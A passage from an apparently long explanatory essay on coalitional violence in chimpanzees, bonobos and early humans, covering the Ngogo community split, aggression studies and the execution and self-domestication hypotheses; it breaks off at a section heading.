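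The community had about 200 members, making it the largest chimpanzee community that researchers knew of. It held together for the first two decades of study, although its members tended to form two loose clusters, one in the Western part of the territory and one in the Central part. About 29% of the chimpanzees switched cluster each year, and 44% of the infants whom researchers could test genetically had parents from different clusters, according to the summary of the paper in the Sciency Thoughts blog post *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026).

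On 24 June 2015, Sandel watched a Western party approach a Central one. The two would normally have mingled, but the Western chimpanzees fell silent when they heard the others, then ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*. The clusters avoided each other for the next six weeks, which nobody had seen before.

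The Western and Central chimpanzees had already stopped breeding together; the last infant with parents from both sides was conceived that March. Western males began to patrol against the Central cluster in 2016, and Central males patrolled against the Western cluster the following year. By then the middle of the old territory had become a border. According to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, the split was complete by 2018, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group.

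Between 2018 and 2024, Western chimpanzees killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants from the Central group. Researchers saw six of the adult killings and 14 of the infant killings, and inferred the rest. The true toll may be higher, because another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared without showing signs of illness. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) gives the killing rate as 3,376 per 100,000 Central chimpanzees a year, or about one in thirty. The median for other chimpanzee populations is about 100 per 100,000. In Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, Sandel says that attacks continued in 2025 and 2026.

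In every attack researchers observed, the aggressors came from the smaller group. In 2018 the Western group had 10 males over age 12, and the Central group had 30. These attacks can still fit the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which concerns the numbers present at an attack, because several Western chimpanzees took part in each one. The median raiding party in the 2014 survey contained nine males, so 10 males who reliably travel together can outnumber members of a larger but more scattered group. Sandel and colleagues think the Western males' closer bonds more than made up for their smaller numbers.

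#### Why the community split

Sandel and colleagues suggest several causes that may have worked together:

- The community was so large that males may have struggled to keep up relationships with all the others.
- Its members competed for food and mates.
- Five adult males and one adult female died in 2014, and some of the males may have linked the two clusters.
- A new alpha male took over in 2015.
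- A respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees in 2017, including one of the last Western males who still had ties to the Central group.

They favour what they call the relational dynamics hypothesis, which holds that changes in a social network are enough to create new groups and then violence between them. Michael Wilson, the lead researcher on the 2014 survey, was not involved in this study and is not fully persuaded. He told Mongabay that shifting relationships clearly mattered, but he wants to know what made them shift, and suggested competition over food or territory. Sandel suspects that food was not short, though his team is still investigating. These causes will be hard to separate with only one well-documented split.

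The only earlier known case was at Gombe in the 1970s, where males from one part of a divided community killed all six adult males and one adult female in the other. Researchers had given the Gombe chimpanzees bananas, which critics could blame for the violence, but nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo. However, Mongabay reports that people caused the 2017 epidemic there. The epidemic came too late to explain the avoidance in 2015 or the first patrol in 2016, but it may have helped end the last ties between the groups before the killing began.

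#### Whether to call it a civil war

Many headlines called the conflict a civil war. Sandel has cautioned against the term, telling Live Science that it made him "sort of nervous" because it means something specific among humans and chimpanzees do not have nations. He also used it himself, however, in an interview with Scientific American. He wants to preserve the difference between fighting strangers and fighting individuals one knows. Wilson prefers "a group fission followed by fighting", because in a civil war at least one side is usually trying to keep the society together.

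The split bears on the three hypotheses about intelligence because many of the males who groomed and patrolled together before 2015 were on opposite sides of lethal attacks after 2018. Their intelligence cannot have changed much in that time, so the change in whom they killed must have come from their relationships and circumstances. This fits the hypothesis that intelligence improves only the means of attack, but it does not show that more intelligent chimpanzees would behave the same way.

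### What an attack requires of the attackers

Chimpanzees on a raid appear able to judge numbers, restrain themselves, work together and think ahead. The evidence is much stronger for some of these abilities than for others.

The clearest evidence is for chimpanzees' ability to judge numbers. Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts*, followed two neighbouring communities at Taï at the same time for about three years, so they knew where both sides were and how many adults were in each party. After a stop near the border, chimpanzees were more likely to advance towards their rivals when they had the larger party. The effect was small but statistically clear. It does not show that chimpanzees count, because a male might instead compare how many voices he hears on each side, or simply feel bolder with more friends around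 him.

Males on patrol also seem to show restraint. They stay quiet for long periods and turn back when the odds are poor. During infanticides, they sometimes take a baby from its mother without killing her, though they easily could. But their silence and retreat may come from fear as much as from self-control, and no experiment has separated the two during a patrol.

Attackers act together, with some holding a victim while others bite, but it is much less certain that they share a plan. Like a fighting ant, each male might follow a simple rule, such as joining in when his companions attack, and an observer would see much the same thing.

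Foresight is the hardest to establish, and the best evidence comes from how chimpanzees use hills at Taï. Lemoine and colleagues found that chimpanzees who climbed a hill near the border stopped there to rest on 58% of trips towards the border but only 25% of trips back towards the centre. Resting is quieter than feeding or walking, and a hilltop is a good place to hear distant drumming. After stopping on a high hill, the chimpanzees advanced about 40% of the time when their rivals were 500 metres away and about 60% when their rivals were three kilometres away. After stopping on low ground, they advanced about 40% of the time at any distance.

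This is what we would expect if chimpanzees climb hills to check whether the way is clear. But the difference between high and low ground narrowly missed statistical significance, and small parties were no more likely than large ones to stop and listen, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Lemoine and colleagues say they did not test planning directly, but their findings make it plausible that chimpanzees think a few hours and a few kilometres ahead.

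At Ngogo, the first killings came more than a decade before the extra births, and there is no evidence that the males foresaw those births. Natural selection can favour a desire to attack isolated strangers because such attacks tend to bring more food and more surviving young, just as it favours a taste for sugar in animals that know nothing about calories. A male that wants to attack and recognises a good opportunity doesn't need to know what his community will eventually gain.

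Chimpanzees must keep track of who belongs to their group, and the Ngogo split is evidence that they can also revise whom they count as outsiders. If they relied only on familiarity, the Western males should have gone on treating their old companions as friends. The University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (2026) quotes Jacob Negrey, one of Sandel's co-authors, who was shocked that decades of friendly contact did not always prevent killing. No one knows whether chimpanzees think about groups as such or only about their relationships with particular individuals.

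Much of this behavior may not require a chimpanzee's mental abilities. Wilson and Glowacki suspect that nearly all animals that can fight are reluctant to do so when outnumbered, and think that psychological abilities common to many primates can be enough for coalitional killing when the circumstances reward it. Their evidence includes three attacks by whole groups of gorillas on males from outside the group, described in Rosenbaum, Vecellio and Stoinski's *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* (2016). The attacks closely resembled those of chimpanzees, even though mountain gorillas do not defend territories and compete little for food. Nobody had seen such attacks until about a quarter of the population was living in large groups with three or more males.

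Chimpanzees therefore fit only part of the strategic hypothesis. They carry out what look like planned attacks, generally when the odds are heavily in their favour, but they still quarrel within their communities far more than people do.

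## Bonobos, whose minds are similar and whose violence differs

Bonobos and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor one to two million years ago, and the Congo River separates them. Like chimpanzees, bonobos live in fission-fusion communities, and their males are larger than females and usually stay in the community where they were born. Yet researchers had only one suspected killing from their years of watching bonobos. At the chimpanzee rate in Wilson and colleagues' 2014 survey, they would have observed or inferred about 21. The comparison is rough, because communities differ in size and chimpanzee killings come in bursts, but the gap is very large.

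If the two species are also about equally intelligent, they are the closest thing available to a natural experiment on whether intelligence explains killing.

### How similar the two minds are

Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, gave the same 16 tasks to 34 bonobos and 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries. All the apes were orphans of the bushmeat trade. Each ape worked alone with an experimenter for three to five hours over several days. The table gives the average share of trials the apes got right.

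| Skill | Chimpanzees (female / male) | Bonobos (female / male) | Clear species difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and tracking hidden food | 69% / 73% | 71% / 67% | None |
| Judging quantities | 67% / 68% | 64% / 66% | None |
| Tools and physical causes | 66% / 65% | 57% / 48% | Chimpanzees better |
| Learning by watching | 16% / 10% | 13% / 5% | None |
| Communicating by gesture | 58% / 56% | 59% / 46% | None |
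| Theory of mind | 40% / 41% | 51% / 54% | Bonobos better |

Theory of mind is an understanding of what others see, want or know. Here it meant following the experimenter's gaze and working out what she was trying to do. Both species differences remained when the researchers compared the bonobos with 34 chimpanzees of similar age and sex.

Neither difference obviously explains the killing. Chimpanzees kill with their hands, feet and teeth, so skill with tools should matter little, and understanding what a victim can see would help an ambusher. The two species were about equally good at judging quantities, the ability for which chimpanzee raids provide the clearest evidence.

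A difference in patience is more of a problem for the comparison. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* cites experiments in which chimpanzees waited longer than bonobos for a larger helping of food, and others in which chimpanzees had better spatial memory. Raiders need something like the patience chimpanzees showed. But the paper cautions that these differences may reflect what the apes pay attention to and care about rather than what they can do.

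Wild bonobos use few tools, yet some laboratory bonobos use them as well as chimpanzees do, or better. Koops, Furuichi and Hashimoto (2015), in *Chimpanzees and bonobos differ in intrinsic motivation for tool use*, found that differences in opportunity did not explain why wild chimpanzees use more tools, but that chimpanzees handled and played with objects more. The premise that the two species have similar minds therefore holds up fairly well, though it does not mean their minds are identical.

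### Male bonobos fight often

Bonobos' reputation for gentleness rested partly on studies that used different methods for bonobos and chimpanzees. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared three bonobo communities at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with two chimpanzee communities at Gombe. The researchers followed individual males and recorded every aggressive act between them and other adults or adolescents aged 12 or over.

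| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Males followed | 12 | 14 |
| Hours of observation | 2,047 | 7,309 |
| Aggressive acts recorded | 521 | 654 |
| Median acts per hour | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| Share in which the male attacked a female | 3% | 32% |
| Share in which a female attacked the male | 16% | 2% |
| Share of the male's own attacks made with other males | 1% | 13% |

The rate of aggressive acts involving males was 2.8 times as high in bonobos as in chimpanzees, and 3.0 times as high for acts with physical contact. News reports often described the 2.8 figure as a comparison of how often males attack, but it also includes acts in which the followed male was the victim and acts between males and females. When Mouginot and colleagues counted only the followed males' attacks on other males and adjusted for party size, the bonobo rate was about 3.4 times the chimpanzee rate, with a 95% interval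 from 1.5 to 7.4.

In both species, males who made more physical attacks mated more often with females whose sexual swellings were at their largest, a rough sign of fertility. The two males with the highest rates of physical attack fathered 80% of the Kokolopori males' offspring. High rank might explain both the attacks and the matings, but these results give little sign that aggression harms a male bonobo's chances of reproducing.

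Mouginot and colleagues suggest an explanation for why chimpanzees, which kill more than bonobos, squabble less. It is based on the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model of animal conflict in which two animals contest a prize worth V. A Hawk fights and a Dove gives way. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of taking the prize, and the loser suffers injuries that do him harm C. Two Doves each get half the prize on average. If C is greater than V, the population settles where animals play Hawk in a fraction V/C of contests. With the payoffs from the ten encounters, a prize of 10 and harm of 30, they play Hawk in one contest in three. If the opponent may call in allies and the harm from losing rises to 100, the fraction falls to one in ten.

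A male chimpanzee who attacks a companion risks retaliation from that companion's allies and may lose a partner he needs on patrol. Male bonobos rarely form alliances with each other, so a one-on-one fight is less dangerous for them. On this account, the coalitions that make chimpanzees deadly also discourage them from petty fights. That would fit Majolo and colleagues' finding of no clear link between mild aggression and killing across primates. But nobody has measured these risks directly, and Mouginot and colleagues had no data on how often bonobos are wounded.

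#### Results from other sites and from zoos

Kokolopori may not be typical. *Comparative analysis of intragroup intermale relationships* (Shibata and Furuichi, 2024) used the same method to study male bonobos at Wamba, also in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and male chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda. Aggression was about equally frequent overall, but physical fights between adult males occurred only among the chimpanzees. Most of the aggression among the Wamba males was between the sons of the two highest-ranking females.

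The findings of the two field studies therefore conflict on physical aggression. Mouginot and colleagues scored each pair of opponents separately, while Shibata and Furuichi scored a clash once however many animals joined in. That difference can change a rate, but it cannot explain why one team saw physical fights between male bonobos and the other saw none. The communities probably differ, and each study covered only a few of them.

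Zoos offer more groups to study and remove many of the differences in food and habitat. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, recorded 3,243 aggressive acts among 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos in 22 groups at 16 European zoos. In this study, which Dunham reported for Reuters, they found no overall difference between the species, either in all aggression or in physical aggression alone.

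The estimate is less precise than the headlines implied, since bonobos could be anywhere from half to more than twice as aggressive as chimpanzees. The species differ more clearly in who attacks whom. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female chimpanzees towards both sexes, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive and mostly targeted males.

Aggression also varied greatly between groups of the same species. The three most aggressive groups included two of bonobos and one of chimpanzees, as did the three least aggressive. A researcher who had studied only one group of each species could have found either species more peaceful, depending on the groups.

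However, none of these zoo groups ever met strangers. Takeshi Furuichi, who co-wrote the Wamba study, told Mongabay (*In zoos, peaceful bonobos are just as aggressive as chimps, study suggests*, 2026) that chimpanzees are considered more aggressive largely because of what males do to neighbouring groups.

### Female coalitions against males

Male bonobos are larger and stronger than females, yet often give way to them. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 30 community-years of records from six wild communities. Females won 1,099 of 1,786 conflicts with males, or 61%. In the five communities with more detailed records, the average female outranked about 70% of the males.

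Individual communities varied widely around these averages. Females won every recorded conflict with males in one community in 1998, but only 18% in another in 2016. Every community had a male in the top position in at least some years. The Max Planck Society's *Female bonobos keep males in check with solidarity* (2025) quotes Barbara Fruth, one of the researchers, as saying that females have "high status rather than unchallenged dominance".

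Surbeck and colleagues tested three explanations for the variation:

- **Winning and losing streaks.** Where there are many males, they fight each other often, and repeated losers may become easy for females to beat. Females should then do better in communities with a higher proportion of males.
- **Control over mating.** When several females seem fertile at once, no male can guard them all, so aggression gains him less. Females should then do better when their swellings overlap more.
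- **Coalitions.** Females should do better when they attack together more often.

Only the third prediction held. Females formed coalitions about once every 11 days in one community and once every 204 days in another, and they won more conflicts in the communities and years with more coalitions. Males were the targets of 85% of these coalitions. The correlation is based on only 15 community-years and was borderline in some versions of the analysis. Causation could also run the other way, if females who are already dominant find it safer to attack together. Still, the females' cooperation is striking because most of them grew up in different communities and are unrelated.

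The triggers for coalitions seem to vary by site. At Wamba, the trigger was mostly male aggression against adult females, while at two other sites it was male aggression against infants. Observers often could not identify a trigger. According to Fruth, coalitions form within seconds, and the females chase the male through the trees, screaming. That looks more like reactive aggression than a planned attack, even though the females act together.

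Serious injuries seem to be rare. Of 57 female coalitions against males in two communities between 2016 and 2018, one injured the male and another may have. If a few such attacks teach males to give way, females can keep males in check without hurting them often.

#### The attack on Hugo

In February 2025, researchers at LuiKotale in the Democratic Republic of Congo saw a far more violent case. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Fruth and colleagues, 2025) describes how resident females attacked an adult male while almost the whole group was present. Nobody helped him, even though some of his close maternal relatives were there.

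Live Science's *'A forest with bonobos has never been so quiet'* identifies him as Hugo, a 19-year-old. Five females bit, beat and stamped on him for about half an hour. He lost most of his hair, several toes, part of an ear and the flesh on his knuckles. Researchers arrived a few minutes after the attack began, so they did not see what started it. Two days earlier, Sonya Pashchevskaya, the lead researcher, had seen Hugo try to grab the infant of one of the attackers, and her team suspects the females were retaliating. If so, the delay makes the attack look less like a sudden outburst, but a second provocation just beforehand would explain it equally well.

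Hugo walked away and then went missing. Without a body, he can only be presumed dead. Pashchevskaya thinks he could not have survived his injuries, but Nahoko Tokuyama, a primatologist at Chuo University who was not involved, notes that male bonobos can spend long periods alone and that some have returned after several months away. Bryon seems to count the case as a killing, since he told KSL's *Are bonobos truly the peaceful counterparts to chimps?* that bonobos never or rarely kill members of their own group, with "one instance reported in 2025".

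Even if Hugo died, one death would not bring bonobos close to the chimpanzee rate of killing. But it would show that bonobos can kill an adult together, so a lack of strength or an inability to coordinate could not explain why they so rarely do.

### Meetings between communities

Bonobos differ most sharply from chimpanzees when neighbouring communities meet. In *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, Samuni and Surbeck (2023) studied grooming, food sharing and coalitions among neighbouring communities at Kokolopori. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that the communities met nearly 100 times in two years and spent 20% of the observation period together. Some meetings lasted an hour and others lasted weeks. Members of different communities accounted for 10% of grooming, 6% of food sharing and 15% of coalitions, in which bonobos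 join to attack a third individual.

Mouginot and colleagues recorded their high rates of fighting between males at Kokolopori too, so frequent quarrels and peaceful dealings with neighbours can evidently exist in the same population.

Meetings between bonobo groups can be tense. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that aggression and cortisol, a stress hormone, both rise in bonobos when groups meet. Brooks, van Heijst and colleagues (2024), in *Increased alertness and moderate ingroup cohesion in bonobos’ response to outgroup cues*, found that bonobos also became more alert and drew somewhat closer to their own group in response to distant signs of outsiders.

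Male bonobos at Kokolopori do not seem to unite against outsiders. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* (2025) reports that males joined 22.8% of the coalition attacks they had the chance to join when no outsiders were around, but only 4% when outsiders were present. Females joined about 19% in either case. Male chimpanzees near a border do roughly the opposite of male bonobos, seeking out their companions and advancing on strangers together.

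#### An infant's death

In August 2024, an infant died after a meeting between two bonobo communities. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male from the Kokoalongo community chased and attacked Rose, a female from the neighbouring Ekalakala community. Fifteen minutes after the conflict began, a six-year-old Kokoalongo female was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter. The carrier's adolescent brother then took the infant, swung her about and dropped her from about three metres. Their mother later carried the infant and held her close. The infant died the next day, and the mother carried the body for two more days.

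This is the first documented case of an infant dying after an attack between bonobo communities. Gareta García and colleagues consider the death a by-product of the attack on Rose, because nobody saw the attackers target the infant, and the female who ended up with the infant seemed to be trying to care for her. They suspect that the adolescent's rough handling contributed to the death, but the exact cause is uncertain.

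The attack on Rose also bears on the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which holds that chimpanzees kill when they can do so at little risk. Bonobos tend to travel in more cohesive parties, so they might kill less because they have fewer such opportunities. But five bonobos caught Rose on the ground and attacked her together. She escaped with genital wounds and was feeding normally by early afternoon. The attackers had favourable odds but did not press the attack far enough to kill her. One case is not conclusive, but with so many meetings between communities, other bonobos have probably had similar opportunities.

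### Why bonobos kill so little

Many explanations start with food. North of the Congo River, chimpanzees often depend on patchy or unreliable food, which makes a neighbour's territory worth fighting for and forces females to spread out. Bonobos, who live south of the river, have a more even supply, so females can stay together and support each other. Bonobos also don't compete with gorillas for food, and they may face fewer predators, in which case males would have less need to defend the group.

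This account is plausible but hard to test, because the two species live in different places and differ in many ways at once. The absence of gorillas cannot be enough on its own, because chimpanzees kill at Gombe and Ngogo, where there are no gorillas either. A defender could reply that the relevant conditions are those in which each species evolved, not those at a particular site today.

Food may also explain less about female grouping than researchers once assumed. *Attractiveness of female sexual signaling predicts differences in female grouping patterns* found that females' sexual swellings explained better than food why the two species differ in how much females group together. However, the study estimated food supply from the time the apes spent feeding, which cannot show whether one forest is richer in food than another.

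Female bonobos have swellings for much longer periods than female chimpanzees, so more females in a community seem fertile at the same time. *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees* suggests that males therefore have less reason to fight neighbours for mates, and that communities that feed together have less need to defend territory. The second suggestion doesn't explain why bonobos tolerate neighbours at their food. *The founder sociality hypothesis* traces part of that tolerance to the ancestors who first crossed the Congo River.

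#### Self-domestication

Brian Hare and two colleagues proposed in 2012 that bonobos had domesticated themselves. If females preferred gentler males, and aggressive males left fewer young, male aggression would decline over many generations. Male bonobos attack females far less than male chimpanzees do, as the hypothesis predicts. But male bonobos at Kokolopori attack each other more than male chimpanzees do, and the more aggressive ones mate more. Bryon and colleagues think their zoo results also count against the hypothesis, since male bonobos were about as aggressive as male chimpanzees.

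Hare accepted in The New York Times (2024) that parts of the idea "clearly need refinement", and suggested studying different kinds of aggression separately. He also insisted on the main contrast, saying "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." Mouginot and colleagues acknowledge that selection may have made bonobos' aggression less severe without making it less frequent, and museum skeletons do show more injuries in chimpanzees than in bonobos.

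Saving the theory this way changes it considerably. Self-domestication is supposed to lower reactive aggression, and most of the squabbles at Kokolopori are probably reactive. If bonobos quarrel as much as chimpanzees but rarely or never plan to kill, they are nearly the opposite of people. The field studies did not separate provoked attacks from planned ones, so this is an interpretation of the evidence.

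#### What female alliances can explain

Female coalitions are the best-supported explanation for one part of the difference. They give a male a reason not to bully females or harm infants, even when no female matches him in strength. They explain less well why males don't kill neighbouring males. In the community where coalitions are rarest, females went a whole year without forming one, and there is no report that the males started to kill, which is a problem for any theory that rests entirely on coalitions. The most likely explanation combines several causes, with food and long female receptivity making killing less rewarding and female alliances deterring it.

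On any of these accounts, the two species differ in violence mainly because of what they want and what their surroundings reward. This is what we would expect if intelligence improves only how animals pursue their goals. Chimpanzees are more patient, so cognition may explain some of the difference, but it would have to explain a gap in killing far wider than any gap in the test scores. Bonobos also have allies, and five of them at LuiKotale showed that they can do a lot of damage, so the species is evidence against the strategic hypothesis if that hypothesis holds that clever animals with allies will generally turn to planned killing.

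Bonobos support the pacifying hypothesis less than their reputation suggests, because their restraint comes partly from the threat of force. Female bonobos join together to stop a male who threatens them or their young, much as male chimpanzees join together to kill a stranger. Both depend on recognising allies and outnumbering an opponent, so the ability to form coalitions can restrain violence as well as produce it.

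## Group executions and the decline of impulsive aggression in early humans

Like female bonobos, men in many hunter-gatherer societies band together against bullies, and they sometimes kill them. Some anthropologists think that such killings, repeated over thousands of generations, explain why people are so much slower to lash out than chimpanzees. If so, one mental advance, the ability to plan a killing together, reduced reactive aggression by making proactive aggression less risky for the attackers.

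### Boehm's execution hypothesis

Unlike chimpanzees, mobile hunter-gatherers have no alpha male who wins his rank by fighting. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called their arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the majority dominates anyone who tries to dominate it. When a man tries to bully the others, they ridicule, reprimand or shun him. If that fails, they may kill him. Wrangham notes in his 2019 review that capital punishment has been recorded among mobile hunter-gatherers on every continent where they lived, and that aggressive bullies are common victims.

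According to Boehm's execution hypothesis, group executions began in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 770,000 to 130,000 years ago, when bullied males started to form alliances that reliably killed violent alphas. An alliance that could kill the strongest male could kill anybody, so it became dangerous to be known as a troublemaker, as consistently selfish or even as a bringer of bad luck. People who behaved in these ways tended to die early and leave fewer children.

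Boehm was more interested in morality than in impulsive aggression. Biologists since Darwin have struggled to explain why people help unrelated members of their group even when helping leaves them worse off. Boehm's answer was that helping is the better option when selfishness can get a person killed. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, compares such helping to a tax that people impose on themselves for protection against the group. He uses "groupishness" for all the tendencies Boehm wanted to explain, including sharing, following norms and caring about fairness and reputation.

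### How language could make killing cheap

Boehm believed that chimpanzees also gang up on disliked despots. This was a problem for his hypothesis, because alpha chimpanzees are still domineering. He suggested that moral outrage made a human group "a still more efficient killing machine", but he was using executions to explain morality, so morality cannot be what made the first executions more effective than chimpanzees' attacks. He also pointed to weapons, but hunters had good spears by 400,000 years ago, well before the skeletal changes that Wrangham takes as signs of a calmer temper, and the earliest known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old.

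Wrangham argues that language made group executions possible. If three weak males want to kill a fourth who can beat any of them, each has to find out whether the others agree without the stronger male learning of it. They have to choose a time and place where he cannot fight back, and each has to trust the others to turn up. Chimpanzees can kill strangers without discussing it because any stranger will do as a victim and all the males in the party are on the same side, whereas within a community nobody can be sure who will side with whom.

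Wrangham calls the human method targeted conspiratorial killing, in which members of a group agree beforehand to kill a particular member. He knows of no other vertebrate that does it. Its main advantage is the low risk to the killers, who improve their odds by planning together, without being any stronger or angrier. In the example of the ten encounters, a win was worth 10 and a loss −30. A subordinate with a 20% chance of beating the alpha in a fair fight can expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −22. If he and his friends ambush the sleeping alpha, with a 99% chance of success, each can expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = +9.6.

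Hunter-gatherers usually choose an executioner in advance, typically a relative of the victim, and he kills by ambush. Sometimes the whole group attacks together, or one man kills on his own initiative and the community approves afterwards. The group's approval protects the killer, because a man who kills without it looks like a danger to everyone and may be killed next. Killing a bully can also be safer than punishing him more mildly, because he could retaliate if he lived.

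My figures don't account for the fact that everyone benefits from a tyrant's death, including people who didn't help kill him, so each person has a reason to let somebody else take the risk. The group may also lose something if the alpha did more than his share in collective efforts. Wrangham assumes that subordinates always gain from killing a selfish alpha if they can do it safely enough, but he acknowledges that nobody seems to have modelled when this is true.

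### Thirteen attacks inside chimpanzee communities

Wrangham's argument depends on chimpanzees being unable to do the same. To check this, he reviewed 13 cases collected by Boehm in which a gang of chimpanzees severely attacked an adult male from their own community. Seven of the victims died immediately or within days.

Alphas were attackers in six cases and victims in only three, though they should have been the usual victims if chimpanzees singled out bullies. Of the three alphas attacked, one died and two lost their rank. In each case the leader of the attack held the alpha position afterwards, so even a successful coalition only replaced one bully with another.

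The attacks also looked much less organised than raids on neighbours:

| | Attacks within the community | Attacks on neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| How they met | The victim joined the attackers in four of the five cases seen from the start | The attackers almost always came to the victim |
| Delay before the attack | Sometimes several minutes | None |
| Number of attackers | Five or fewer in more than half the cases | Six or more in nine of ten killings of adult males |
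| Help for the victim | Reported in two cases | None |
| Length | Sometimes more than two hours | Usually 10 to 20 minutes |

The death of Pimu, an alpha male at Mahale in Tanzania, shows how such an attack can develop. He was grooming a rival when he bit the rival's hand for no obvious reason. The rival bit him in the face, and a noisy fight followed, which two other males tried to break up. Nine minutes after it began, the rival had gone and Pimu was wounded. Four more males then arrived and attacked him on and off for over two hours, although two others partly defended him. Alofu, who led the attack, became the new alpha. He had apparently heard the fight and recognized an opportunity, which requires some intelligence but no prior plan with the other males.

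Thirteen cases is a small sample, and researchers know three of them only from the aftermath. The comparison of six with three is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a community has ten adult males, one of them the alpha, and all are equally likely to be attacked, we would expect about one alpha among 13 victims. There were three, and at least two other victims were former alphas, so holding the top rank may well be dangerous. Wrangham's argument about planning is stronger. None of the attacks shows signs of prior agreement, and a coalition that always replaces one bully with another cannot select against bullying.

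### What would follow if the hypothesis is true

Executions could make people less hot-tempered over generations only if hot-tempered men left fewer children and tended to pass on their temper. The typical victim would be a man who flew into a rage whenever anyone challenged him, while his killers acted calmly and survived. Reactive aggression could therefore decline while proactive aggression stayed high. Wrangham thinks this selection began shortly before 300,000 years ago, or about 12,000 generations ago.

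He also says it would be valuable to work out how many executions this would take. The breeder's equation can give a rough estimate. In it, the change in a trait per generation equals the inherited share of its variation multiplied by the difference between the average parent and the average member of the population. Suppose that half the variation in reactive aggression is inherited, that one man in 5,000 is executed before he has children, and that the executed men all come from the most aggressive tenth of men, who average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

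- The executions lower the average among fathers by 1.75 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00035 standard deviations.
- Mothers are unaffected, so the average across all parents falls by half as much, 0.000175.
- Half of that is inherited, so the next generation is calmer by about 0.00009.
- Over 12,000 generations, the total is about one standard deviation.

A change of that size would make the average person today calmer than about 84% of people at the start. Executions could therefore be very rare and still have a large effect, but only if bullying has no benefits. Alpha males usually father more than their share of offspring. If a surviving bully has twice as many children as other men, executions will select against bullying only if more than half of all bullies are killed before they reproduce. A coalition that can kill a bully can presumably also stop him from monopolising food and women, which would reduce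 his advantage. Still, the necessary execution rate could be anywhere from negligible to very high, depending on how large that advantage was.

If the execution hypothesis is true, intelligence made our ancestors calmer indirectly, by giving weak males a safe way to kill strong ones, which selected against impulsive aggression. This is close to the hypothesis that intelligence makes aggression more strategic, but adds that strategic aggression reduces the impulsive kind. It would also help explain why people can be peaceful within their own group yet kill outsiders, since the group had reason to execute men who terrorised their companions but much less reason to execute men who killed strangers.

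In Wrangham's account, domination continued after the alpha males were gone. The coalition that had held bullies in check now had power over everyone and could impose its will on nonconformists of all kinds. People evolved to conform and to punish others who did not. Greater tolerance then allowed better use of language, which made later conspiracies easier to organise.

### Faces, foxes and genes

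We have no way to count executions from 300,000 years ago, so the evidence that they happened and reduced impulsive aggression is indirect. Much of it comes from skeletons. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which are about 315,000 years old and among the earliest known of *Homo sapiens*, have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brow ridges than the skulls of earlier humans. Since then, human bodies have become lighter and the sexes more alike. Archaeologists use several of the same changes to tell the bones of domestic animals from those of wild ones.

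A fox experiment is the main reason for thinking that a short face might indicate a calm temper. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues in Novosibirsk began breeding silver foxes for tameness. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020) describe the test in *Human Social Evolution*. An experimenter put a gloved hand into a young fox's cage and watched how the fox reacted. The researchers did not train the foxes, and they let only about the tamest 10% of each generation breed.

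Within ten generations the foxes were seeking out human contact. Some also had floppy ears, curly tails, white patches or shorter snouts. They bred more often, and their stress hormone levels fell. Because the experimenters had selected only for tameness, the other traits looked like by-products of it. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome.

A popular explanation for the syndrome involves neural crest cells, which migrate through the early embryo and develop into parts of the skull, pigment cells, the adrenal glands and other tissues. According to *WBSCR Locus* (2025), early domestication typically favours animals with less active adrenal glands and lower stress hormones, but that alone cannot explain changes in the coat and skull. If fewer neural crest cells reached their destinations, an animal might become calmer, paler in patches and shorter in the face all at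 once.

There is some evidence that this happened in people. In *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region identifies BAZ1B*, Zanella, Vitriolo and colleagues (2019) found that BAZ1B, a gene on chromosome 7, regulates many other genes in neural crest cells. People who are missing one copy of the stretch of chromosome that contains BAZ1B have Williams syndrome, which gives them distinctive faces and often makes them unusually friendly to strangers. According to Wrangham's summary of this work, the gene's lower activity in *Homo sapiens* makes neural crest cells form and migrate more slowly than they would have in Neanderthals or Denisovans, another extinct group of humans. Genetic comparisons date selection on such genes to around 300,000 to 500,000 years ago.

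Shilton and colleagues accept that BAZ1B affects the face, but point out that nobody has shown selection against aggression caused the change. Diet, climate or mate choice might have caused it instead. They also give little weight to the wider genetic overlap between people and domestic animals. One study compared 742 human genes with 691 genes from dogs, cats, horses and cattle, all showing signs of selection, and found 41 on both lists. If there are about 20,000 genes in all, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 26. Human faces may also have changed partly because brains did, a link that *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) describes as plausible.

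### Doubts about the domestication syndrome

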